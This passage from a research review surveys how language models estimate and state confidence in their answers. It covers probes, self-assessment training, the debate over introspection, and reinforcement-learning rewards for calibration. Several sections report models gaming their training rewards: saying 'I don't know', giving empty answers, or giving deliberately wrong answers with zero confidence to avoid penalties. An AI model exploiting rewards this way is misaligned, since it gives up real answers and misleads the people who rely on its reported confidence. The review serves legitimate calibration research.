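| Held-out questions | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model's confidence was close to its accuracy where it was reliably right, but far too high where it was reliably wrong. Its confidence never fell below 0.25, the accuracy of a random guess among four options. On many questions its accuracy was lower than that because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

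The other models showed broadly the same pattern. On the medical and general exam questions, the correlation with output consistency was on average 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher.

#### The effect of distance

To find out whether arithmetic is a special case, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on the held-out questions from all five dataset variants. Confidence trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but output consistency on the exam questions. Confidence trained on the exam questions followed output consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic. Closeness to the calibration set therefore seems to explain the difference, since the subject of the test doesn't. The questions have to be very close for confidence to follow accuracy, as even ophthalmology was too far from the other medical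 topics.

The researchers also measured each test question's distance from the training set. They used a separate model to convert each question and its options into 1,024 numbers, then averaged the cosine distance from the test question to its 100 nearest training questions. The farther a question was from the training set, the closer the models' confidence was to their output consistency, relative to their accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Each data point averages ten models with five training runs each, so the relation may be weaker for a single model.

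The result also depends on which layer the probe reads. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle layer and repeated the training, the correlation between confidence and distance fell to 0.07. Confidence still followed output consistency about as well as before on the exam questions, but on arithmetic it no longer clearly followed accuracy more closely than consistency. Its overall correlation with accuracy also fell, to 0.55. The probe can therefore detect output consistency before the last layer, where the network is about to produce its token probabilities, but following accuracy seems to require later layers.

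Early in training, the model's confidence began to reflect how consistent its outputs were. On the exam datasets, confidence later matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but this improvement didn't extend to the held-out topics. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns to estimate how concentrated its own answers are, which works for any question, and separately learns how well it performs on particular kinds of question, much as an outside observer might. On arithmetic, the adapted network may instead have learned enough from 108,000 training problems to recognize the right option and predict whether the original model would choose it.

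#### Why a firm false belief gets through

Pretraining teaches a model to predict its training text, some of which is false. If many documents repeat that people use only a tenth of their brains, the model may give that claim as high a probability as a true one. A signal that measures how concentrated the model's answers are will then be high for both claims. Yax and colleagues conclude that such errors may not be detectable from inside the model.

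The same problem arises when a model has no belief about the particular case but has a strong default, such as "English" for the original language of an obscure film. If only half the obscure films that users ask about are in English, a confidence based on output consistency will be much too high for these films, where the pretraining data are sparse. Adding marked questions about such films to the calibration set could lower the model's confidence, but the results suggest this correction would apply only to similar questions.

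"Undetectable" may be too strong, because probes that Tan and colleagues trained on unmodified models could partly separate repeated errors from correct answers. A trained signal could in principle use the same information in the hidden states.

The study by Yax and colleagues also has a narrow scope. The questions are all multiple choice, and the models answer without writing out reasoning that could expose or correct some mistakes. The distances between questions come from a single embedding model, and another model might give different distances.

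More importantly for extrapolation, the study tests distance only from the calibration set, and the pretraining data very probably cover ophthalmology, philosophy and multiplication. The study therefore can't show how confidence changes as questions get further from the pretraining data.

### Asking "do you know?" separately

A model may endorse an answer simply because it has just written it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using two separate prompts. In one, they ask the model a trivia question, such as which city the actor David Soul comes from. In the other, they include the same question but ask only whether the model knows the answer, and the model replies "yes" or "no" without seeing its answer to the first prompt.

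Counting how often this self-assessment matches the result can be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, had a match rate of 90.7 per cent, but it answered 92.7 per cent of the questions correctly. It would have matched more often by saying "yes" every time. Park and colleagues therefore use a measure from psychology:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model outputs "yes", and the false alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions for which it does. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. With a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4, d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. A model that outputs "yes" equally often for correctly and wrongly answered questions has a d′ of 0.

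The percentages in this table follow from the rates that Park and colleagues report for trivia questions.

| Model | "Yes" when its answer is right | "Yes" when its answer is wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B before training | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

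After training, a 3-billion-parameter model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than these much larger commercial models did. But the commercial models received no such training, and newer versions have since replaced them.

#### Training by random variation

According to Park and colleagues, ordinary training with gradients can't connect what a model does in two separate prompts. They used evolution strategies instead, which need only a score for each version of the model:

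1. Make several copies of the model and add small random changes to all the weights of each copy.
2. Give every copy both prompts for a batch of questions. A right answer earns one point, and a self-assessment that matches the result earns another.
3. Average the random changes, giving positive weight to those from copies that scored above average and negative weight to the rest. Apply a small step in this direction to the original model and repeat.

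The point for a right answer keeps the model from earning reward by declining to answer. When the researchers rewarded only matching self-assessments, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to the trivia questions, so its self-assessments were correct when it said it didn't know the answer. A lower learning rate prevented this, but accuracy on the questions still fell from 42.9 to 35.7 per cent. When the researchers rewarded both right answers and matching self-assessments, accuracy was 41.9 per cent.

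Evolution strategies raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 on Qwen2.5 1.5B, but other methods also worked. Supervised training on yes-or-no labels, modelled on the work of Kadavath and colleagues, reached 0.40, and the better of two reinforcement-learning methods reached 0.70. The other methods also used information about which answers were right, so the size of the gap may depend partly on how well the researchers tuned each one.

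Park and colleagues also compared their method with the fine-tuning of Kapoor and colleagues. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Kapoor's method nearly eliminated the calibration error, reducing the ECE from 73.3 to 2.1 per cent, but made the confidence only slightly better at distinguishing mistakes from correct answers, raising the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.64. Evolution strategies raised the AUROC to 0.75. The comparison isn't entirely even, because evolution strategies also raised the model's accuracy from 36 to 51 per cent, so the two methods were tested on different sets of errors.

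#### Tests beyond the training questions

The training questions all came from one trivia collection, TriviaQA, but d′ also improved on three other question collections without further training. This held for all three sizes of Qwen model tested. The improvement also carried over to a different prompt, which told the model to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer.

The model's willingness to say "yes" transferred less well. On a collection of real search questions, d′ for the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0.34 to 0.84, but the share of its self-assessments that matched its results fell from 83 to 62 per cent. The reported figures imply that before training, the model claimed to know the answer to about 9 per cent of these questions and got 12 per cent right. After training, it claimed to know about 48 per cent and got 23 per cent right. As with P(IK), training made the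 model better at ranking new questions but did not give it the right overall level of confidence.

Park and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 1.5B on facts it couldn't have learned in pretraining. They took a set of questions about invented events, on which the model originally scored 1.5 per cent, and fine-tuned it on half of the questions and answers. They then trained its self-assessments on ordinary trivia only. On the invented events, its accuracy was about 51 per cent, and d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. At 0.65, a model that outputs "yes" for half the questions it gets wrong would do so for about 74 per cent of those it gets right.

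This experiment comes closer to testing extrapolation than most, because the researchers controlled whether the model had seen each fact. Accuracy was near 50 per cent, which suggests that most of the questions the model got right were from its training half. Its self-assessment may therefore have partly separated facts it had seen from facts it hadn't. But memorizing questions during fine-tuning is very different from reading a fact once or twice among trillions of tokens, and the test used only one small model.

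### The dispute over introspection

Researchers disagree about whether a report such as "I know this" comes from introspection. Some count any report caused by an internal state as introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a stricter standard with two conditions.

The first is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal information that can't be inferred from the input alone. A model that reports low confidence because a question looks hard doesn't need privileged access, since an outside reader could make the same judgment from the question.

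The other condition is second-order computation. The model must form a representation about one of its own states, such as "my answer was a guess", and not merely use that state. For example, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state become unusually large. The message might be accurate every time, but the program would only be responding to the size of the numbers.

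#### Predicting labels made from hidden states

Singh and colleagues tested these conditions on three earlier studies. In one, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to a direction in the model's hidden states. They showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model succeeded, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activity.

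Singh and colleagues found that the labels could be predicted from the sentences alone. In one version, the direction came from a probe trained to separate descriptions of ethical violations from harmless ones, so a model could do well by judging the ethics of each sentence. When they shuffled the labels before training the probe, the direction no longer had an obvious meaning, and the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. In another version, a simple classifier matched or beat the model using only the input embeddings, the numbers assigned to each token before any layer processes them.

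Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a fact a model learned in training and a claim in its prompt, such as "the capital of France is Rome". They measured how strongly each claim was present across the model's layers, sorted the measurements into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. A classifier given only the embeddings for "France" and "Rome" did at least as well. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier predicted the strength of the learned fact correctly 57 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the model itself.

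The classifier's result shows that the names alone contain enough information for the task. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier uses how common the names are, which would make this apparent self-knowledge another effect of frequency. The classifier may not be a better learner than the model, since it learned from more examples than the 30 in the model's prompt.

#### Detecting an altered hidden state

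An experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) provides stronger evidence. He added the direction for a concept to Claude's hidden states and asked whether the model detected an injected "thought". Claude sometimes did, and it rarely reported one when nothing had been injected. The input contained no clue about the injection, so the experiment meets the condition of privileged access by design.

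Singh and colleagues ask whether such a model detects the injection itself or only that something is unusual. They couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey used, so they ran the experiment on open models. They also added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original two conditions, but they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. When asked to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell an injection from a manipulated prompt.

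Singh and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence that language models can introspect, but they don't claim that models can't. They also acknowledge that passing their harder test wouldn't prove second-order computation, because a model could learn to recognize the mark each kind of interference leaves. Claude might have done better on the harder test than the open models did.

#### Evidence from fine-tuned models

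The criticism covers pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. Singh and colleagues exclude models trained specifically to report on themselves, because fine-tuning may create a special mechanism for the task. Their experiments therefore don't refute the results on P(IK) or those of Yax, Park and their colleagues, though the same two conditions still apply.

The evidence for privileged access is stronger in fine-tuned models. In a study by Binder and colleagues (2024), a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Binder and colleagues note that a model could do this by simulating its response internally and reading off the result. That would be privileged access without second-order computation. A model whose confidence follows output consistency could work the same way, by starting to answer the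 question and measuring how concentrated the possible answers are.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between products, such as flats or refrigerators, for 100 imaginary people. Each person had randomly assigned weights for five attributes, and the training data showed only the choices. When asked for the weights, the model gave numbers that correlated at 0.54 with those that actually drove its choices. Training it to report accurately raised the correlation to 0.74 for kinds of product that the reporting examples hadn't covered. The model couldn't have guessed random weights from the prompt, but fine-tuning may have stored a fact about each person's preferences that the model could look up without observing its own decisions.

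Other results are evidence against privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Song and colleagues (2025), who asked models whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's answers matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models'. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports a similar failure when models predicted their own sampling temperature, and concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* likewise calls the overall evidence mixed.

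A model that fails to report a state may still contain information about it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) raises the possibility that models suppress an introspective signal that researchers can still recover from the token probabilities.

Some later work agrees that better evidence about mechanisms is needed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) agrees that accurate reports alone often can't establish introspection. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report simple internal signals whose causes researchers can check. It takes no position on whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning, but suggests testing this by training a different model to predict the original model's responses.

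Such a test would also clarify what confidence training teaches. Researchers could give an outside model the same questions and marks, and check whether it predicts the original model's errors equally well. Kadavath and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own P(IK), and Kapoor's models could judge other models' answers. These results suggest that an outside model would match much of the original model's accuracy in predicting those errors.

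### Useful reports without introspection

A confidence signal can be useful regardless of the philosophical status of the process that produced it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, and it can control a heater whether or not it represents temperature in any deeper sense. Similarly, a reader deciding whether to check a birth year only needs confidence to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

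How a model arrives at its confidence matters to developers because it affects when the signal will fail. Confidence that depends only on how hard a question looks may stay the same after the model learns the answer. Park and colleagues' test with invented events checks for something like this. Confidence based on output consistency should rise as the model learns, but it will also be high when the model has learned something false.

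Even perfect introspection wouldn't be enough to flag a false belief that the model holds firmly, because the model could accurately report that it is certain. To flag the error, a developer needs information from outside the belief, such as a document, a better-informed model or a record of the model's mistakes on very similar questions.

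## Reinforcement learning that rewards calibrated confidence

Fine-tuning a model to predict how its answers will be graded usually doesn't change how it answers. Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence together. The model answers a question, states how sure it is, and gets a reward for the whole response. Developers already train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so adding confidence to the reward is a small change. But the reward they normally use depends only on whether the answer is right.

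### What a reward for right answers leaves out

Under the normal reward, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Suppose a model has a 3 per cent chance of guessing the village clerk's birth year. A guess earns 0.03 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favours the guess. The reward is also the same whether the model presents its answer as a guess or as a certainty.

A common algorithm for this training, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each question, then makes those that earn more than the group's average reward more likely and the others less likely. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single right response. They argue that the model will then be just as certain when it answers similar questions wrongly.

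After Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics with GRPO, its average confidence on competition problems rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This measure is similar to expected calibration error (ECE), but it includes only groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy.

### Preference training and probabilities

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had already reported a similar problem in *Just Ask for Calibration*, where training on human preferences generally made the token probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less well calibrated. They then asked whether chatbots could state better-calibrated confidence in words or numbers.

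Many commercial models didn't provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured confidence as the share that matched the most common answer. The table compares this share with the probability the model stated when asked, either for a single guess or for the best of four. The figures are ECE on 1,000 science questions.

| Model | Agreement of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
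|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than sample agreement for every model when the model had to consider four guesses, but with one guess it was worse for both Claude models. For Claude 1 and Llama-2, stated confidence was also worse at picking out the answers most likely to be right, so better calibration didn't always mean better ranking.

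Asking a model how confident it is works less well after reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model this way, and its stated confidence was then 85 to 100 per cent on all kinds of questions.

A more recent experiment isolates one way that learning from comparisons can distort probabilities. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict which of 12 possible outcomes occurs when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an obstacle. They knew the true probabilities because they had simulated each push under all 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error.

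They continued training the model on truthful comparisons of which of two candidate outcomes was closer to what had actually happened. They used the Bradley-Terry formula, which is widely used in preference training. It increases w/(w + l), where w is the model's probability for the closer outcome and l is its probability for the other. Afterwards, 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability had moved onto outcomes that none of the 80 simulations for that push produced.

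As a simpler example, suppose the cube ends up on the left 50% of the time, on the right 50% of the time, and never in the middle. When left is compared with middle, left wins if the cube went left, and middle wins if it went right, because the middle is closer to the right than the left is. Every pair of candidates therefore splits its wins evenly, and the formula fits best when each of the three places has a probability of one third.

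More comparisons would not correct this. When Shi and colleagues used the same comparisons with a formula that took the judge's rule into account, the shift was at most 1.4 points, so the problem came from the objective, not the data. The experiment shows that truthful comparisons can make accurate probabilities worse, but it covered only one small model and one task, and people who compare chatbot answers don't judge them by closeness to an observed outcome.

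### A reward that makes honesty pay

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected squared gap between confidence and outcome is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. The absolute gap is not a proper scoring rule. If p = 0.3, its expected value is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is smallest when the stated confidence q is 0.

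The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this score alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared gap from the usual reward for a right answer:

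reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)², which simplifies to p² − (q − p)². The table shows the reward for an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
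| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that reports its true probability p of being right receives an average reward of p². It therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability accurately. In theory, then, rewarding calibration doesn't require sacrificing accuracy.

However, RLCR adds little reward when a model improves on questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5 to 10 per cent adds 0.05 to the usual reward but only 0.0075 to the RLCR reward. Raising it from 90 to 95 per cent adds about 0.09 to the RLCR reward.

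### Rewards that invite wrong answers

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. If developers subtract it from the usual reward, an honest model earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.3, the expected reward of an honest attempt is −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is better. The honest attempt earns more only when p is above about 0.65. A larger bonus for right answers would lower this threshold, but no finite bonus would bring it to zero.

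Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a game where the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. With the logarithmic score, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. With the Brier score, it predicted the draw correctly 34.4 per cent of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model's accuracy and calibration were only slightly worse with the logarithmic score than with the Brier score.

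*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can learn to exploit such rewards on practical datasets, though only on some questions. Even the Brier version becomes exploitable if its penalty is weighted above 1. With a weight of 2, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct receives an average reward of 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5.

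Among rewards without this flaw, developers can choose how heavily to penalize overconfidence compared with underconfidence. Under RLCR, stating a confidence 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, stating 0.5 lowers the expected reward by about 0.036, while stating 0.1 lowers it by only 0.024. Models trained with rewards of this kind tended towards underconfidence compared with the others. Underconfidence may be the better error in a warning signal, but changing the penalty doesn't give the model more information about which answers are wrong.

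### How much of the calibration carries over

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For a third of the questions, the paragraphs included both of those needed for the answer. Another third included only one of them, and the rest included neither. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1.

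They tested the model on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six datasets it had not been trained on. The table also includes a classifier, a second model of the same size that they trained to predict whether the ordinarily trained model's answers were right.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six others: ECE | Six others: AUROC |
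|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the six other datasets, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse than in the base model, while RLCR roughly halved the base model's calibration error. RLCR also did better than the classifier, which requires running a second large model. RLCR's AUROC hardly fell, so its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones carried over almost completely.

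The confidence values themselves transferred much less well, with an ECE seven times as high as on HotpotQA. If a model matched RLCR's accuracy on each of the six datasets but always stated a confidence of 0.5, its average ECE would be about 0.23 and its Brier score 0.25. RLCR scored 0.21 on both. Outside the training domain, its confidence values were therefore only slightly better as probabilities than a constant 0.5, although they were far more useful for ranking answers.

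The results for each dataset suggest what went wrong.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 |

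Judging from these figures, the model's average confidence was probably near 0.46 on SimpleQA and near 0.61 on CommonsenseQA. Its accuracy differed by 79 percentage points between the two datasets, but its confidence differed by only about 15. Its confidence seems to have stayed close to a level that suited its training questions, since it got about 44 per cent of held-out questions of that kind right. Supervised confidence training had a similar weakness, because it improved the ranking of new questions but didn't get the overall level of confidence right.

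A low ECE on a single dataset can also be luck. Another classifier in the study, trained with the Brier score, had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA but 0.42 on CommonsenseQA and 0.63 on GSM8K, which is what one would expect from a classifier that gives low confidence to almost everything.

SimpleQA comes closest to testing extrapolation. When asked who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the ordinarily trained model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100 per cent confidence. The RLCR model answered David W. Schiedek with 25 per cent confidence and noted in its analysis that he was not a well-known figure in the field. The winner was Annick Bricaud, so both models were wrong, but only the RLCR model gave the reader a reason to check. However, such warnings are not reliable across SimpleQA as a whole, where the RLCR model's AUROC is 0.60.

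The six datasets were new to the calibration training but, as in most such tests, may have appeared in the pretraining data. The experiment also didn't include a check of which SimpleQA facts appear in Qwen's pretraining data, so its results can't distinguish facts that were missing from that data from facts that Qwen learned badly.

The choice of training questions also affects calibration. When Damani and colleagues trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on five other datasets. On SimpleQA its ECE was 0.54, much worse than after training on HotpotQA, so learning calibration on mathematics evidently does less to help a model judge its confidence in factual answers.

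RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty. Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Removing the analysis raised RLCR's ECE on the six other datasets from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the ordinarily trained model lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39.

RLCR also reduced the ECE of other models on these datasets compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, from 0.48 to 0.20 for OLMo-2 7B and from 0.29 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B.

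### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was less accurate on difficult mathematics after training with RLCR than after ordinary reinforcement learning. They attribute this to a conflict between updates that improve accuracy and updates that improve calibration. They assume that correct responses tend to come with higher confidence, so making them more likely also raises the model's average confidence. But if the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires lowering that average.

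This is compatible with the proof that accurate, honest answers earn the highest reward under RLCR, because two goals can share the same best solution and still conflict during training. RLCR's weak incentive to improve on hard questions may also contribute. The loss of accuracy on HotpotQA was less than one percentage point.

Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) uses one reward to train only the reasoning and answer tokens and another to train only the confidence tokens. For the confidence reward, DCPO compares the stated confidence with a target based on both whether the response was right and what share of the group's responses were right. The group's share is a steadier target than the mark on a single response. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of success, a single response is marked 0 or 1, while the share of right answers among 16 responses is typically within about 0.1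 of 0.3.

On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO lowered the average ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128. DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO and was 4.3 per cent more accurate than RLCR. These mathematics results don't show whether the improvement carries over to factual questions.

Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute gap between the model's stated confidence and a target. If the target were only whether each answer was correct, this reward would push confidence towards 0 or 1. Including the share of correct answers in the group should weaken the effect, but the reward still doesn't guarantee that an honest probability earns the highest expected reward.

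### Confidence values that start out bunched together

Reinforcement learning can adjust only the responses that a model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. For each model, fewer than 5 per cent of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered at a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong.

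Suppose a model should state a confidence of 0.2 but does so in only one response out of a thousand. If it generates 32 responses per question, as in Damani and colleagues' work, the chance that any of them states 0.2 is about 3 per cent. Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of a confidence value limits its average update, so rare values change slowly even when they would earn a high reward.

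Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model had mostly shifted between a few confidence values it used often to match its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower. This reliance on a few values may also help explain why RLCR left Qwen3-8B with an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B. Damani and colleagues had started from the base version of Qwen2.5, which used the whole range of confidence values after training.

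Wang and colleagues add a stage of supervised training, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each question and mark them.
2. Give each response a target confidence halfway between its own mark and the share of the 50 that were right. If 15 were right, the target is 0.65 for a right response and 0.15 for a wrong one. The average target is still 0.30.
3. Select equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61 per cent of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1.
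4. Train the model to state the target confidence on all selected responses, but to imitate the reasoning and answers only of the right ones.

CalibSFT reduced calibration error and improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones when combined with each of five reinforcement-learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO. Accuracy stayed about the same. The tests covered 16 benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, and the general reasoning benchmarks were outside the training domain.

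### Using agreement between answers

Another way to deal with noisy right-or-wrong marks is to base the training target on how much a model's answers vary. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sample several answers to each question, convert them into embeddings, and compute an entropy from the similarities between the embeddings. The entropy is low when the answers mean nearly the same thing. They use Platt scaling to turn it into a probability that the answer is wrong, then use reinforcement learning to train the model to state that probability. After training, the model needs only one response to give the probability.

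They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia and search questions, then tested it on similar questions and on school mathematics. For comparison, they trained the same model using the Brier score, calculated from whether each answer was marked right or wrong. Neither method changed the model's answers.

| Training target | Similar questions: ECE | Similar questions: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC |
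|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.52 | 0.322 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong marks | 0.157 | 0.83 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.072 | 0.82 | 0.032 | 0.67 |

The entropy target produced a much lower ECE on mathematics but was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the difference is in the overall level of confidence. With only one new dataset, that level could have been right by chance. Like output consistency, the entropy target also fails to detect errors that a model always repeats.

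In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to train a model so that agreement among its answers is a better sign of correctness. They observe that a model trained with RLCR can state very different confidences for responses that give the same answer. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), doesn't ask the model to state its confidence. It rewards right answers for agreeing with the others in the group and wrong answers for disagreeing with them.

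Suppose that five of eight sampled answers are right, two share the same error and one has a different error. Each right answer agrees with four of the seven others and gets an extra reward of 4/7, or 0.57. The two matching errors each disagree with six of the seven others and get 0.86, while the unique error gets 1. Training adds these extra rewards to the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and gives them more weight as it proceeds. The usual reward is necessary because the extra rewards alone can favour varied wrong answers.

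After training, Yu and colleagues compute the semantic entropy of sampled answers and use e^(−entropy) as the confidence. They trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on three other question collections. The table gives averages over those collections. Rewarding Doubt, an earlier method, scores stated confidence with a capped logarithmic rule.

| Method | Llama: ECE | Llama: AUROC | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: AUROC | Mistral: ECE | Mistral: AUROC |
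|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, semantic entropy | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| RLCR | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| CSR | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

CSR had the highest average AUROC for all three models, but its ECE was clearly lower than Rewarding Doubt's only for Llama. Part of CSR's advantage over stated confidence comes from sampling several answers per question. Semantic entropy, which requires no training, also had a higher AUROC than RLCR for each model.

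CSR is especially relevant to errors that a model repeats, because it rewards a wrong answer less when other responses agree with it. But it can make these errors less consistent only if they come up in training, so a model could repeat a false belief as consistently as before if the training questions don't cover that subject.

### Several answers with probabilities

A single confidence score doesn't tell the reader what the alternatives are, and it can be inconsistent with the scores the model gives other answers. When Damani and colleagues repeatedly sampled the RLCR model on unfamiliar datasets, it sometimes gave contradictory answers such high confidence that their scores added up to more than 1.

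In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several answers in one response, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of right answers in the list minus the average squared gap between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). In one of their examples, the model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each. If only pneumonia counted as right, the average squared gap would be (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.09)/3, or about 0.25, and the reward would be about 0.75.

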